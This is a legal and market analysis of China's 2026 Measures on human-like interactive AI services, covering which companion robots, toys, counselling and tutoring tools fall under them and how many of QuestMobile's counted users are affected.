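The distinction between company and intimacy doesn't take the U1 outside Article 2, which names companionship as an example of emotional interaction, but it matters for Article 14, which bans virtual partners for minors. A photo caption in the same press article describes companion humanoids as able to provide psychological healing for teenagers, which would not suit an adults-only product.

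法治日报 asked two law professors, Zhang Li and Huang Yinxu, and the lawyer Wang Fei about companion robots. Zhang assumed that the Measures apply to them. Zhang said makers should complete ethics reviews, filings and assessments before a robot goes on sale, and should not advertise that it can replace family affection or cure loneliness. Huang did not question the assumption, and Wang discussed only the use of owners' data. None of the three explained why a robot counts as a "service", although the final text dropped the word "products", which was in the CAC's draft.

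A robot that speaks through an online model plainly comes with a service, but it is less clear whether one with a built-in model does. *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (赛迪研究院, 2025) describes companion apps as relying on models in the cloud, and companion devices as having models built in. Someone who buys such a device and never connects it arguably receives no service. Several duties in the Measures, such as monitoring safety, keeping logs and suspending the service if a serious risk appears, also depend on a lasting link with the user. But Article 2 does not mention the internet, and a company that sends out updates still provides something after the sale.

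Zhang advises makers to process data inside the robot where possible, to protect privacy in the home. A maker that processed all data there could argue more strongly that it provides no service and need not comply with the Measures. Officials would probably reject that argument if the robot's main attraction is its conversation, since an owner can become just as dependent on the robot offline.

The Measures deal with only part of the risk. 段 and colleagues doubt that a body alone makes people more attached to an AI, because many robots still look and move unlike humans. They expect the risks to grow as robots become more lifelike. They see the main change as the machine's constant presence in the room, where it can collide with people and its sensors can record private life without anyone noticing. They add that companion robots may need an expert ethics review under separate rules, because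 those rules list systems that strongly affect people's emotions. Four days after the U1 launch, two industry groups called for ethics and privacy safeguards. The industry ministry's planned standard for humanoids would add limits on emotional companionship.

The U1 and similar robots are therefore covered, unless a maker can show that it provides nothing after the sale.

### AI toys and robot pets

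Shenzhen's 跃然创新 makes CocoMate, a device that fits inside an official doll of the superhero Ultraman. It talks to the child in Ultraman's manner and offers company and sympathy, according to Xinhua's *从玩具到伙伴 AI玩具“玩”出新赛道* (2026). The company's head of public relations said its toys had moved from "function" to "companionship". Another toy, Fuzozo (芙崽), detects its owner's mood, responds in a human-like way and has a long-term memory. It uses Doubao's model, among others. ByteDance removed custom characters from the Doubao app in July, but other companies' companion products can still use its model. Fuzozo's maker, 珞博, runs the toy's service, so it is more likely than ByteDance to be the provider under the Measures.

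Neither toy looks like an ordinary person, but both probably still imitate a "natural person", because the features that Article 2 lists do not include appearance. Ultraman is an alien, yet the toy talks, sympathises and reacts as a person would. If the character had to be human, a companion app could avoid the Measures by making its virtual boyfriends non-human, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

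The same reasoning applies to a toy cat that complains about its day and remembers its owner's exams. It is covered because it talks like a person, even though it has a cat's body. A robot cat that purrs when stroked, learns who feeds it and sleeps on command is probably outside the Measures, even though touch could count as one of the "other forms" of interaction. It may have moods and its owner may love it, but it imitates an animal's behaviour and does not talk.

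董 and 汪 propose a list of typical cases that includes AI pets, but it might not settle whether the silent cat is covered, because their general clause would still require a service to imitate a natural person. Regulators would have to decide whether the list adds to the clause or only gives examples of it.

Journalists treat AI toys as covered. *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026), a news report published two days after the Measures took effect, found that most AI toys for minors did not yet meet the requirements. Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* likewise says companion robots with memories face new limits, and describes the line between adult collectible and children's toy as blurred for Fuzozo. The toy is covered either way, but the distinction affects how its maker may sell it. A talking toy for six-year-olds needs a guardian's consent for every child and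 may not play the role of a little brother. A collectible for adults may play that role, though its maker would still need a way to detect when a child is using it.

Toys are also harder to check than apps, because the Measures don't give toy shops a duty like the one Article 25 places on app stores. If a toy works with a phone app, the app store can check the app. Otherwise, regulators have to find the toy themselves.

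### Smart speakers and companions for old people

Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, has talked to a smart speaker every day for two years. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), a Beijing Review article, describes her asking it about the weather and what to wear, and thanking it for the answer. On her phone, she asks an AI assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes, whether her blood pressure tablets are safe with cold medicine, and why her clivia's leaves are turning yellow. Chen sees the AI as a companion that never loses patience when she forgets an answer and asks again. She said that her children have their own lives and that she feels more at ease with the speaker around.

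Chen's speaker, as the article describes it, answers questions about coats and rain, so it falls within the exclusion for answers to knowledge questions. Her two years of daily use are certainly continuous, and she gets comfort from the speaker, but that comfort comes from reliable answers and a patient manner that is the same for every user. If that were enough to bring the speaker under the measures, a radio programme with a regular host would differ from a human-like interactive service only in its technology.

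Suppose an update lets the speaker start conversations. At six each evening it asks Chen whether her daughter has called, recalls that she was disappointed yesterday, and suggests that they look forward to Sunday together. The speaker looks the same and has the same owner, but the measures now cover the service because it responds to her loneliness as an end in itself and does so every day.

The measures don't cover some products for old people. Xinhua describes an AI toy that reminds them to take medicine and keep medical appointments, plays old songs and tells stories from history. Reminders and songs can help care for someone without being *emotional* care in the sense of Article 2. The toy would need a closer look if it asked who used to dance with them to a song and brought up the answer the next day.

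Article 6 encourages companionship for old people, but its wording suggests that this does not exempt elder-care companions. In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, the article encourages "providers of human-like interactive services" to extend their work into this field, and those providers are by definition already covered. Article 15 also gives them extra duties towards elderly users, which would have little purpose if companions for the elderly were exempt.

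Tian Feng, the research institute head who reported Shanghai's removal of 14,000 characters, told Southern Metropolis Daily that emotional companionship for old people and those with special needs would become a licensed business, with clear conditions for entry and room for higher prices. The Measures do not require such a licence, but they do require assessments and filings, which may have a similar effect on small firms.

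A device that sustains conversation to keep an old person company is covered, however useful it is.

### Counselling and health tools

Emotional support is one of the three examples in Article 2, and 郭 lists psychological healing among the fields where human-like services are spreading. The list of excluded services does not include counselling. So a chatbot that presents itself as a counsellor, talks to a student every week about her panic attacks and asks how she has coped since the last session meets all the tests. It meets them even if the course ends after eight weeks, because the Measures require continuity but do not require the service to be permanent.

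Under Article 31, a human-like interactive service that also involves health care, finance or a similar field must comply with the Measures and, *at the same time* (同時に in the Japanese translation), with the rules of the authorities responsible for that field. The provider of a counselling tool therefore cannot call it a health product and answer only to the health authorities. Similarly, a virtual girlfriend service that recommended an investment fund would have to comply with both the Measures and the financial rules.

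Article 31 does not bring a health tool within the Measures if the tool fails the tests in Article 2. An app that asks nine questions about mood, calculates a score and advises the user to see a doctor has no continuing emotional exchange with the user, and neither does a recorded voice that counts breaths. The health authorities may have rules about what Chen's assistant tells her when she asks about her tablets, but Article 31 does not apply to the answer if the assistant is not a human-like interactive service.

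The redraft by 董 and 汪 could change the result for medical tools, because it lists only "non-medical" counselling. A hospital could then argue that its therapy chatbot's main function was to treat an illness, not to build a lasting relationship, and that 董 and 汪 had deliberately left such tools out. Under the present text, a provider gains nothing by calling its counselling medical.

A tool built for repeated counselling conversations is covered, while one that only measures, reminds or instructs is not. Some tools fall between the two. For example, a sleep diary might reply "That sounds like a rough night" after each entry and then suggest a fixed bedtime. That reply alone doesn't make the diary a companion. If users begin to write about their marriages and the diary follows up on what they wrote, coverage depends on whether the company built it to do so.

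### Study tutors and customer service

Article 2 conditionally excludes study tools and customer service. Both normally belong to what 董 and 汪 call functional interaction, in which the exchange serves a task.

An AI tutor called Emma, for example, might help a 17-year-old practise spoken English. It would ask about his weekend, correct his past tenses, remember for the next lesson that he likes basketball, and tell him "Well done, I'm proud of you." These exchanges are friendly, personal and continuous, but they all serve the lesson, so the tutor is outside the Measures.

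One evening he mentions that his girlfriend has left him. Emma switches to Chinese, stops correcting him and spends an hour consoling him. That hour alone does not count as continuous emotional support. But over the next month the app invites him every night to "talk to Emma" about how he feels, with no English in the conversation. The company now provides continuous emotional support as well as lessons, so the Measures apply. Because he is under 18, the company must also not let Emma act as his girlfriend.

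In this example, the language helps distinguish practice from comfort. The maker of a mathematics tutor wouldn't have that clue and would have to look at what the follow-up messages are for.

A customer service chatbot can handle a dispute for weeks without forming a relationship with the customer. For example, an airline's chatbot may express sympathy while helping a man change his flight to his mother's funeral, and return to the case four times. It is outside the Measures because the sympathy is incidental to changing the ticket. A cosmetics company's chatbot is covered, even if the company calls it customer service, if it plays a caring older sister who asks customers about their break-ups, remembers their former boyfriends' names and writes again on Valentine's Day to recommend a lipstick. It may not play this role for anyone under 18, since virtual relatives are prohibited for minors.

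New York's law deals with such a bot more directly. According to 董 and 汪, it excludes a company's customer-service system if the system handles only things like business information, product explanations and account queries. The older-sister bot goes well beyond that list. Article 2 leads to the same result, but an official first has to decide that the interest it shows in the customer's love life is emotional interaction and not just a sales technique, and it is probably both.

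### Digital humans in videos and live streams

A digital human is an on-screen figure that looks like a person, such as a virtual newsreader, idol or shop assistant. The CAC has drafted separate rules for digital humans, the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (数字虚拟人信息服务管理办法). *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) gives the start of the definition in English: virtual figures in "non-physical environments" that simulate human appearance and are made with technologies such as computer graphics and AI. 黄春林, a lawyer at the firm Huiye, quotes the full Chinese wording in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*. It includes figures controlled by either a real person or a computer, and requires them to have features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality.

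These rules are not yet in force. The CAC published the draft on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* then listed it as "processing consultation". On 5 August, 陈兵 (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, was still urging the authorities to bring it into effect soon. No final version is known as of early December. Until there is one, digital humans come under older rules. 解, 任 and 周 think the 2023 rules on deep synthesis, which govern synthetic media, may already apply to virtual idols and AI dubbing.

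The draft differs from the Measures in what it requires a figure to imitate. It concerns human appearance, and needs no emotional exchange, continuity or even AI, while the Measures need no face. As a result, each covers services that the other does not:

| Service | The Measures | The draft on digital humans |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only virtual boyfriend | Yes | No |
| Companion robot | Yes | No, because it exists physically |
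| Virtual newsreader with a script | No | Yes |
| Virtual idol whose every word comes from a hidden actor | No | Yes |
| AI girlfriend with an animated human face | Yes | Yes |

The Measures can cover one use of a digital live-streaming host and not another. A host that sells rice cookers to 5,000 viewers and answers questions about the cookers' size is presenting products and serving customers. Fans may feel attached to the host, but it has no lasting exchange with any of them. If the company then sells private conversations in which the host remembers each fan's troubles, the Measures cover those conversations but not the sales stream.

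The two sets of rules would also divide responsibility differently. Under the draft, a shop that rents a digital host would share duties with the host's supplier. In 陈兵's summary, whoever actually controls the figure bears final responsibility. Under the Measures, the provider may be the supplier rather than the shop.

Companies whose services come under both would have other duties besides avoiding emotional dependence. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* lists security assessments, algorithm filing and stronger data protection among the draft's requirements. According to 段 and colleagues, a company would also have to get a person's separate consent before using their sensitive personal data to model them, delete the figure if they withdrew consent, and keep a visible "digital human" label on screen.

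The draft also has rules on using the likeness of the dead. Luo Mengmeng's "grandfather" on Doubao, with its copied voice and remembered habits, didn't need a face to fall under the Measures. If a company offered her the same character as a moving portrait, the Measures would still govern how it talked to her, and the draft, once in force, would also govern the use of her grandfather's face.

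## What must a covered service do, and when does its size matter?

If a user tells a character on a companion app that they are about to hurt themselves, the Measures require the company to step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The Measures impose no such duty on the provider of a general assistant outside the definition, though China's other AI rules still apply.

That duty is the same whatever the app's size. Size matters mainly under Article 9, which requires content controls and staff suited to the type and scale of the service, and Article 22, which makes user numbers one of several triggers for a safety assessment.

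### Duties towards users

The table groups the main duties, based on シティユーワ法律事務所's translation.

| Situation | What the provider must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the service | Not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing dependence a goal | 10 |
| Sign-up | Ask for the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact | 12 |
| Any conversation | Make clear that the user is talking to AI | 18 |
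| Every two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time | 18 |
| Signs of excessive dependence | Show a pop-up or similar notice that AI wrote the replies | 18 |
| Extreme emotion | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help | 13 |
| Clear danger to life, or serious financial loss | Intervene, offer help and reach the guardian or emergency contact | 13 |
| The user wants to leave | Stop promptly | 19 |
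| The user is under 18 | Switch to a minor mode or take other measures under state rules | 14 |
| The user is elderly | Give guidance and prominent warnings, and answer requests for help | 15 |
| Handling chat data | Protect it, let users copy and delete it, and limit sharing and training | 16 |

Article 10 concerns a company's aims. If a company paid its product team a bonus for every extra hour users spent with its characters, officials could treat the bonus as evidence that dependence was a goal. Article 10 may be easier to enforce than Article 8's ban on inducing dependence, because Article 8 also mentions damage to the user's real relationships, which is hard to prove.

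The two-hour reminder applies to every user. Latham & Watkins lists it among the steps for users who show signs of excessive dependence, but the Japanese translation puts it in a separate sentence without that condition. The reminder only tells users to watch the time, which is milder than the reminder to pause in the draft reprinted by the news site 环球网. An adult who talks to a virtual husband for five hours will see two reminders and can ignore both, because the Measures set no time limit for adults.

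The duty to intervene also covers financial harm. If a retired man tells his AI companion that he has just sent his savings to a stranger who promised to double them, the provider must offer help and contact the daughter he named at sign-up.

董 and 汪 object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by age alone, whereas China's Civil Code also considers mental condition when deciding whether someone can act for themselves. They propose that providers ask users with an intellectual disability or mental illness for a guardian or emergency contact at sign-up, but Article 12 already requires this information from users in general. Their other proposal would change more, because a provider would need consent from such a user's chosen contact before offering emotional companionship. They say the contact should not be a barrier to the service, but a consent requirement would be one, and some people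 might hide an illness to avoid it.

Article 19 also forbids providers from obstructing a user's exit by continuing the conversation. A character that answers "goodbye" with "Don't you love me any more?" and keeps talking would break this rule. The draft applied the exit rule only to emotional companionship services, but the final text applies it to all human-like interactive services.

Article 16 of the final measures requires a provider to get separate consent before training a model on a user's chat data if that data is sensitive personal information, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The draft required separate consent for all chat data. A provider would now need it to train on a conversation about depression, but probably not on one about a favourite film. Companion chats often mix the two, so many companies may find it simpler to ask for consent to all training.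 段 and colleagues warn that companies that now use chats unless the user opts out may have to change their systems. Zhang Li told 法治日报 that a company should ask about training separately and prominently rather than rely on a general clause in its terms.

A provider may not share chat data with third parties unless a law allows it or the person with rights over the data clearly agrees.

Services may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and their minor mode must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. Xue Jun told 宋 and 温 that even after a user passes an age check at sign-up, the provider must check again if the user's behaviour suggests that they are not the adult they claimed to be.

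### When is a safety assessment due?

Under Article 22, a provider of a human-like interactive service must assess its safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office in any one of these cases:

1. It launches such a service, or adds related functions.
2. New technology or a new application changes the service in a major way.
3. The service has at least 1 million registered users, or at least 100,000 monthly active users.
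4. There are security risks that could affect national security, the public interest or similar matters.
5. The CAC or another responsible authority has specified a further case.

A provincial or national cyberspace office can also order an assessment.

Suppose two developers launch a companion app with 200 users. They must assess the service at launch. If they later let characters telephone users, that probably counts as an added function and requires another assessment. Replacing the language model also requires one if it changes the service in a major way. When the app reaches 100,000 monthly users, they must assess it again, even if only 300,000 people have ever registered.

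Launch and user numbers are separate triggers for an assessment, as 解, 任 and 周 correctly state, so small services can need one too. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft had no exemption from the assessment, and the final text has none either. Some commentary gives the impression that only large services need an assessment. When citing Article 22 to Southern Metropolis Daily, Tian Feng mentioned only its user thresholds. Latham & Watkins lists all the triggers in its table of duties, but in its advice on next steps it tells only providers that meet the thresholds to begin preparing reports.

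Operators of small services that were already running on 15 July have a better argument that they don't need an assessment. The Measures have no transitional provision, so the operator of a companion app that opened in 2024 and has 30,000 monthly users could argue that the app launched before the duty existed and that nothing since has triggered it. That argument would fail once the operator added a human-like function, and officials could order an assessment at any time. The operator's other duties, such as providing crisis help, would apply regardless.

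The assessment under Article 23 covers safety measures, training data, the handling of crises and complaints, protections for children and old people, and past safety problems. The provider must also report how many people use the service, how long they use it and how old they are.

Article 22 requires the provider to submit a report but does not say that it must wait for approval. The provincial office reviews reports in writing every year. If a provider has not carried out an assessment as required, the office must set a deadline for a new one and may inspect the provider's premises. Fan Kefeng told Guo that the supervision measures still needed more detail.

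### Which users count towards the thresholds?

贾 and 龙 thought it would be fairly easy to tell whether a provider had reached the thresholds. That is true for a companion app, but less so for a general assistant with a small companion feature. Suppose an assistant has 20 million monthly users, and 60,000 of them use its one companion character. Article 22 doesn't specify whether to count all 20 million or only the 60,000.

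If officials count all of the service's users, the service passes the threshold on the day it adds the character. If they count only the character's users, it needs 40,000 more to reach the threshold. The company must do an assessment when it adds the character in either case, so for a new feature the counting method mainly determines whether growth requires another assessment.

Whether to count the whole app's users or only the feature's matters more if the character was already in the app before 15 July. The company might then argue that it has added nothing since the Measures took effect. It would still need an assessment if the whole app's users count, but might not if only the feature's users do.

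Tian evidently counts the whole app, since he told Southern Metropolis Daily that Doubao and Qwen would easily reach the thresholds. The thresholds only trigger an assessment, so they don't support his conclusion that the apps' many user-made characters would bring them unlimited responsibility for review. Responsibility for content comes from other articles, which also apply to a platform with a dozen characters.

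Counting only the feature's users probably fits the text better. Article 22 applies to providers of human-like interactive services, and the ordinary assistant is not one. Article 23 also requires figures on the service's users, and data on 20 million people who mostly want recipes and translations would obscure the age and habits of the 60,000 who confide in the character.

This method has difficulties too. People register with the app, not with a single character, so the threshold of 1 million registered users would be hard to apply. The company would also have to decide whether someone who opened the character once by accident was an active user. A separate companion app would avoid both problems. Tian expects this separation to become standard among large platforms because it lets them build review, age-grading and anti-addiction systems around the riskier service.

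### Checks by app stores

Article 25 requires app stores to check the safety assessments and filings of apps that offer human-like interactive services. It has no exception for small apps, so a new developer will probably need an assessment before a store can list its app. If an app breaks the rules, the store must take a step such as refusing to list it, displaying a warning, suspending it or removing it.

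段 and colleagues describe the arrangement as a double check, by the provider and by the app store that distributes its app. The second check depends on the store recognising that the app is a human-like interactive service. If a developer lists an AI "older sister" as a study app and submits no assessment, the store has to notice that the description is wrong.

The Measures also give app stores little direct reason to check carefully. Article 30, which sets the penalties, refers only to providers of human-like interactive services. The Measures set no fine for a store that ignores its duty, though the store could face action under other rules.

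### Fines and the loss of a product

Officials must first apply any penalty that another law or administrative regulation sets for the violation. Some of those penalties are much heavier. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

Where no other penalty exists, Article 30 works in stages:

| Stage | What officials can do |
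|---|---|
| Violation | Warn or publicly criticise the provider, order a correction by a deadline, and require it to suspend new registrations or related services |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | Order the provider to stop the service, and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Actual harm to life or health | Add a fine of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Latham & Watkins converts the highest fine to about $30,000. The largest ordinary fine is less than the price of UBTech's cheapest companion robot, which costs 119,800 yuan. An order to stop the service could affect all the robots at once.

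An app, too, can lose more money from being taken down than from a fine. If Maoxiang earns about $2.27 million a year from iPhone users, as 王智远 estimates, the ordinary maximum fine of about $15,000 equals roughly two and a half days of that revenue. A district office in Hangzhou had another app, EchoMe, taken down under earlier rules, and it was unavailable for at least 54 days. Over 54 days, Maoxiang would lose about $336,000, or 22 times the fine. This doesn't include later revenue lost from users who move to another app and never return.

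Officials can also stop new registrations at the first stage, without first imposing a fine, which would hurt a young app that depends on growth. The threat to the product is therefore a stronger reason to comply than the fine, which fits Xue's view that compliance costs and legal risk drove the withdrawals of July 2026. Companies that stay in the market must also pay for the checks. Huang Wenhong told Cui that the rules would raise costs in the short term and squeeze out some low-quality characters built only to attract traffic.

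Zhang Li nevertheless wants companies to pay more when they misuse personal data. Zhang would also rely on the Personal Information Protection Law's rule that a company must prove it was not at fault.

### What can users do for themselves?

Cui Jingzi, a postdoctoral researcher in law at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argued in 法治日报 on 26 November that the Measures need fuller rules on users' rights. Cui thinks that an "AI" label gives users too little information, that a service should also explain its limits and important charges, and that a counselling chatbot should state clearly that it has no professional qualification.

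Cui would also let users adjust the features that strengthen an emotional bond. A user could then keep a companion's memory but turn off its nightly messages. The Measures let users leave the conversation or delete their chat history, but give them no general right to make the relationship less intense.

The ban on emotional manipulation is broad, so Cui proposes a list of forbidden designs, including making users feel guilty to stop them leaving and using promises of exclusivity to draw them into irrational spending. An inspector could test for guilt-tripping by trying to leave and reading the character's reply. The spending rule is harder to test because someone would have to decide when spending is irrational. For example, a declaration of love on Xingye costs only 2 yuan, but a user could buy one every night.

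Cui also wants human review of automated risk warnings. Software might mistake a novelist's dialogue for a suicide threat and alert her mother. Article 21 requires a complaints system but doesn't require a person to review the complaints.

The Measures contain no provision on compensation, so a user who is harmed must rely on other laws. Cui suggests a user might sue for breach of contract if a provider deleted memories it had agreed to keep. Compensation for mental distress would require serious harm. In a case about personal data, the company would have to disprove fault, but the user would still have to prove the harm and its cause.

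Much of the evidence is in the company's own logs, so Cui proposes clearer ways for courts to obtain the technical reports, chat logs and risk records that regulators collect. The proposal would help only users of services that officials had already investigated.

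## What does the figure of 446 million users count, and how many of them use covered services?

The Chinese research firm QuestMobile estimated for the first quarter of 2026 that 446 million people in China opened at least one AI-native app in a month. Most of them used Doubao or another general assistant, and the Measures probably don't cover ordinary chat with an assistant. Stand-alone companion apps, which the Measures cover, probably reach a few per cent of the 446 million. Nobody has published the exact share, and some people use covered services that QuestMobile counts in other categories.

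### What QuestMobile counts

An AI-native app is a stand-alone mobile app built around AI, such as Doubao or Xingye. Someone who opens Doubao once in March counts as one monthly user, the same as someone who talks to a virtual husband on Xingye for five hours a day. Someone who uses both apps should appear only once in the total.

QuestMobile released its first-quarter figures on 21 April (每日新闻摘录, 2026, *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首*). Some accounts round the March total to "over 440 million". QuestMobile estimated the total number of internet users that month at 1.28 billion, according to the newsletter China Innovation Watch (2026), so about 35% of them used an AI-native app.

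The total leaves out people who used AI only in other ways, which QuestMobile counts separately. The table gives QuestMobile's figures for mid-year and for September, the latest month available. The September figures come from 杨 (2026), *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, a report on the technology site DoNews.

| Way of using AI | May or June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-native apps | 499 million | 546 million |
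| AI features inside other apps | 644 million | 639 million |
| Phone makers' own AI | 755 million | 783 million |
| Programs installed on a computer | 18 million | 26 million |

The September column adds up to almost 2 billion, far more than the number of people online, because one person can appear in more than one row. Someone who uses a phone's assistant, the AI inside a payment app and Doubao appears in three rows.

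Phone makers' AI also includes software that people may never talk to. OPPO's suggestion service, which had 115 million monthly users in September, recognises a situation and offers something useful without waiting for a question. QuestMobile calls this "unconscious" triggering, and it is very different from emotional companionship.

QuestMobile has evidently changed its categories. It counted 591 million users of native mobile apps in March 2025, as 天天值得买 (2026) recounts in *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告*. The March 2026 figure of 446 million is a quarter lower, yet China Innovation Watch reports that the number of people using generative AI grew by 61.7% over the same period. If native apps grew at that rate, the comparable figure for March 2025 was about 276 million. The older report ranked the assistants of Huawei and OPPO just behind DeepSeek, so its native apps probably included phone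 makers' assistants, which now have their own category.

### The total has grown by 100 million since March

QuestMobile's count reached 461 million in April and 499 million by the middle of the year. TechNode's *questmobile chinas ai native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) dates the second figure to May, while 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*, dates it to June. Both report 85.4% growth over the year, so they are reporting the same figure. June is more likely, because the report that TechNode summarises also has June data for Doubao.

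Apps in QuestMobile's AI-generated content category had 537 million users in August, according to *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026). This category seems to be much the same as AI-native apps, since its total falls between the June and September totals for those apps. The September total of 546 million is 22% higher than the first-quarter figure.

Some of the early growth came from large subsidies that Alibaba and other companies offered around the Spring Festival in February. People opened the apps to collect money, so that month's user count is a poor measure of how many wanted to talk to them. But the total kept rising for months afterwards, so the subsidies can't explain most of the 446 million.

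Analysys, a rival firm, counted 577 million monthly users of AI apps in July, as 김 (2026) reports in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*. Growth of 1.8% over the previous month implies about 567 million in June, 68 million more than QuestMobile's figure. But Analysys counted only 338 million Doubao users in July, while QuestMobile had already counted 382 million. The higher total and lower Doubao count suggest that Analysys includes more kinds of app, or assumes that fewer people use several apps.

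The gap of 68 million is more than three times the combined users of Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, so an estimate of the covered share can't be precise.

### General assistants dominate the total

In March, Doubao had 345 million monthly users, Qwen 166 million and DeepSeek 127 million. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) also finds that Doubao is about twice as large as the second-largest app. All three have far more users than any companion app.

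Together the three apps had 638 million users, 192 million more than the 446 million total for all native apps, because people who used more than one of the three were counted once for each. Someone who used all three adds two to the excess, so at least 96 million people must have used more than one. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that nobody used only other apps, such as Yuanbao or Xingye.

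The same problem affects companion apps. If Xingye and Maoxiang each had 5 million users in China, together they would reach between 5 million and 10 million people, depending on how many used both. Fans of AI characters seem quite likely to try several apps. Adding up the apps' user counts would therefore overstate how many people use companion apps, and counting only the largest app's users would understate it.

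About 77% of the people in the March total used Doubao. The proportion was almost the same in September, when Doubao had 419 million users. The covered share therefore depends more on whether the measures cover ordinary chat with Doubao than on whether they cover all companion apps combined.

QuestMobile's usage data also suggest that most conversations with assistants are short. In September the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or less than two minutes each time. At that rate, it would take almost a month to reach the two hours after which a covered service must remind a user of the time. DeepSeek's users averaged 136.7 minutes and Yuanbao's 78.6. Most users seem to ask a question and leave, although these averages could hide a minority who talk for hours.

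Daily user counts are a better measure of habitual use than monthly ones. After the Spring Festival, Doubao had about 140 million users a day and Qwen about 30 million. So around two in five of Doubao's monthly users opened it on a given day, but fewer than one in five of Qwen's did. Many of the 446 million use AI only now and then, which makes a continuing relationship with it unlikely.

김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환…AI 네이티브 앱 이용자 5억4600만명*, reports that time spent per person in AI-native apps rose 44.2% in the year to September, and takes this as a sign that AI has become part of daily life. Daily use makes it easier for a service to count as "continuous" under Article 2, but doesn't make the service emotional.

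### From a few per cent to nine-tenths

The covered share depends on which services the count includes. The table compares four possible counts with the 446 million.

| Services counted | Monthly users | Compared with 446 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xingye and Talkie | About 20 million | 4.5% | Includes users abroad and leaves out other companion apps |
| QuestMobile's AI social category | 70.3 million | 16% | Dates from November 2025 and is not limited to native apps |
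| Doubao, if its ordinary chat were covered | 345 million | 77% | Ordinary chat is probably outside the Measures |
| All general assistants with their own app, on the same assumption | About 400 million | About 90% | Applies a proportion from September to the March total |

**Companion apps.** MiniMax reports Xingye and Talkie together in its listing prospectus, with about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. Talkie serves users outside China, so the Measures don't apply to it. Xingye would have 5 million users, or 1.1% of the 446 million, if it accounted for a quarter of the combined total, and 10 million, or 2.2%, if it accounted for half.

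The 20 million figure also leaves out Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and many smaller companion apps. It would be right for China only if these apps together had as many users, after removing duplicates, as Talkie has abroad, which is possible but would be a coincidence. A reasonable guess is that 5 to 20 million people use stand-alone companion apps, or roughly 1% to 5% of the 446 million. The lower end is less certain because it depends on an assumed split of users between Xingye and Talkie.

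QuestMobile's wider category, AI social services, had 70.3 million users in November 2025. That was about 23% of the native total for the same month, which was probably a little over 300 million. Dividing the 70.3 million by 446 million gives 16%, which is hard to defend because the native total was much smaller in November. Dividing it by the September 2026 total gives 13%.

None of these percentages is a true share, because the category is not part of the AI-native total. According to 杨's autumn traffic report, people use AI social interaction mainly through features inside other apps, so many of the 70.3 million may never have opened an AI-native app. Comparing the 70.3 million with everyone online is safer, and gives about 5.5%.

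The category may also include services that the measures do not cover. A dating-app feature that suggests opening lines is plausibly "social", but it has no continuing emotional exchange with the user. Conversely, a counselling chatbot may be covered even if QuestMobile files it under health. Market research firms sort apps by purpose, and Article 2 was not written with those categories in mind.

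If ordinary chat with a general assistant counts as a covered service, the share of users covered is very large. In September, 1.157 billion people used a general assistant in some form, and native apps made up 42.7% of that use, according to 杨's third-quarter report. If that percentage applies to the number of users, about 494 million people used a general assistant through its own app, roughly 90% of everyone who used a native app that month. The same proportion of the 446 million users in March would be about 400 million people.

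The covered share is a few per cent if the measures cover companion apps but not ordinary assistants, and about 90% if they cover both. It is unlikely to fall between those figures unless officials decide that an assistant is covered only for the people who confide in it. In that case, if one in ten of Doubao's March users had confided in it regularly, that would have been 34.5 million people, well above the combined figure for Xingye and Talkie. The national survey of schoolchildren found that about a third chatted with AI or told it private thoughts, so one in ten seems plausible for children, though it may be too high for adults.

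### What happened when the custom characters went?

The first-quarter total was counted before Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdrew custom characters, so it includes some people who were using covered services inside a general assistant. No company has published how many. Doubao had 345 million users in March, so if 5% of them had talked to a companion character, that would have been about 17 million people. The withdrawals may have removed as many people from covered services as use all the stand-alone companion apps combined.

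Doubao still grew, from 382 million users in the middle of the year to 419 million in September. This partly supports 王智远's claim that the characters mattered little to Doubao's activity, but an app can lose its most devoted users and still grow if enough new people join for other uses, such as homework help.

Qwen fell from 167 million to 158 million users over the same period. But DeepSeek, which was not among the apps that withdrew characters in July, fell by almost exactly the same proportion, from 130 million to 123 million. We can therefore infer little about Qwen's characters from its decline.

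QuestMobile says that people used native apps fewer times in the third quarter because of a "retreat of 智能体" (agents). The term probably refers here to custom characters rather than task agents, because QuestMobile also reports that use of office agents through native apps rose more than sixfold in a year.

Average monthly uses per native-app user fell by about 7%, from 92.7 in the middle of the year to 86.6 in the third quarter, and time per person fell by about 5%, from 183 to 174 minutes. QuestMobile describes the change as a natural sorting of users by value rather than a loss. New users could also account for some of the fall, since they often open an app less than established users do, and the total number of users grew by 47 million between June and September. The fall was small, so the characters accounted for at most a modest part of how people used these apps.

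### Covered users may account for more of the time

The share of users on covered services can understate how much of the market the Measures affect, because it doesn't measure how long people use them. 김 reports that AI companion services had the longest use time of any type of AI app in Analysys's July data. A person who talks to a character for an hour a day spends about 1,800 minutes a month doing so, ten times the September average for native apps.

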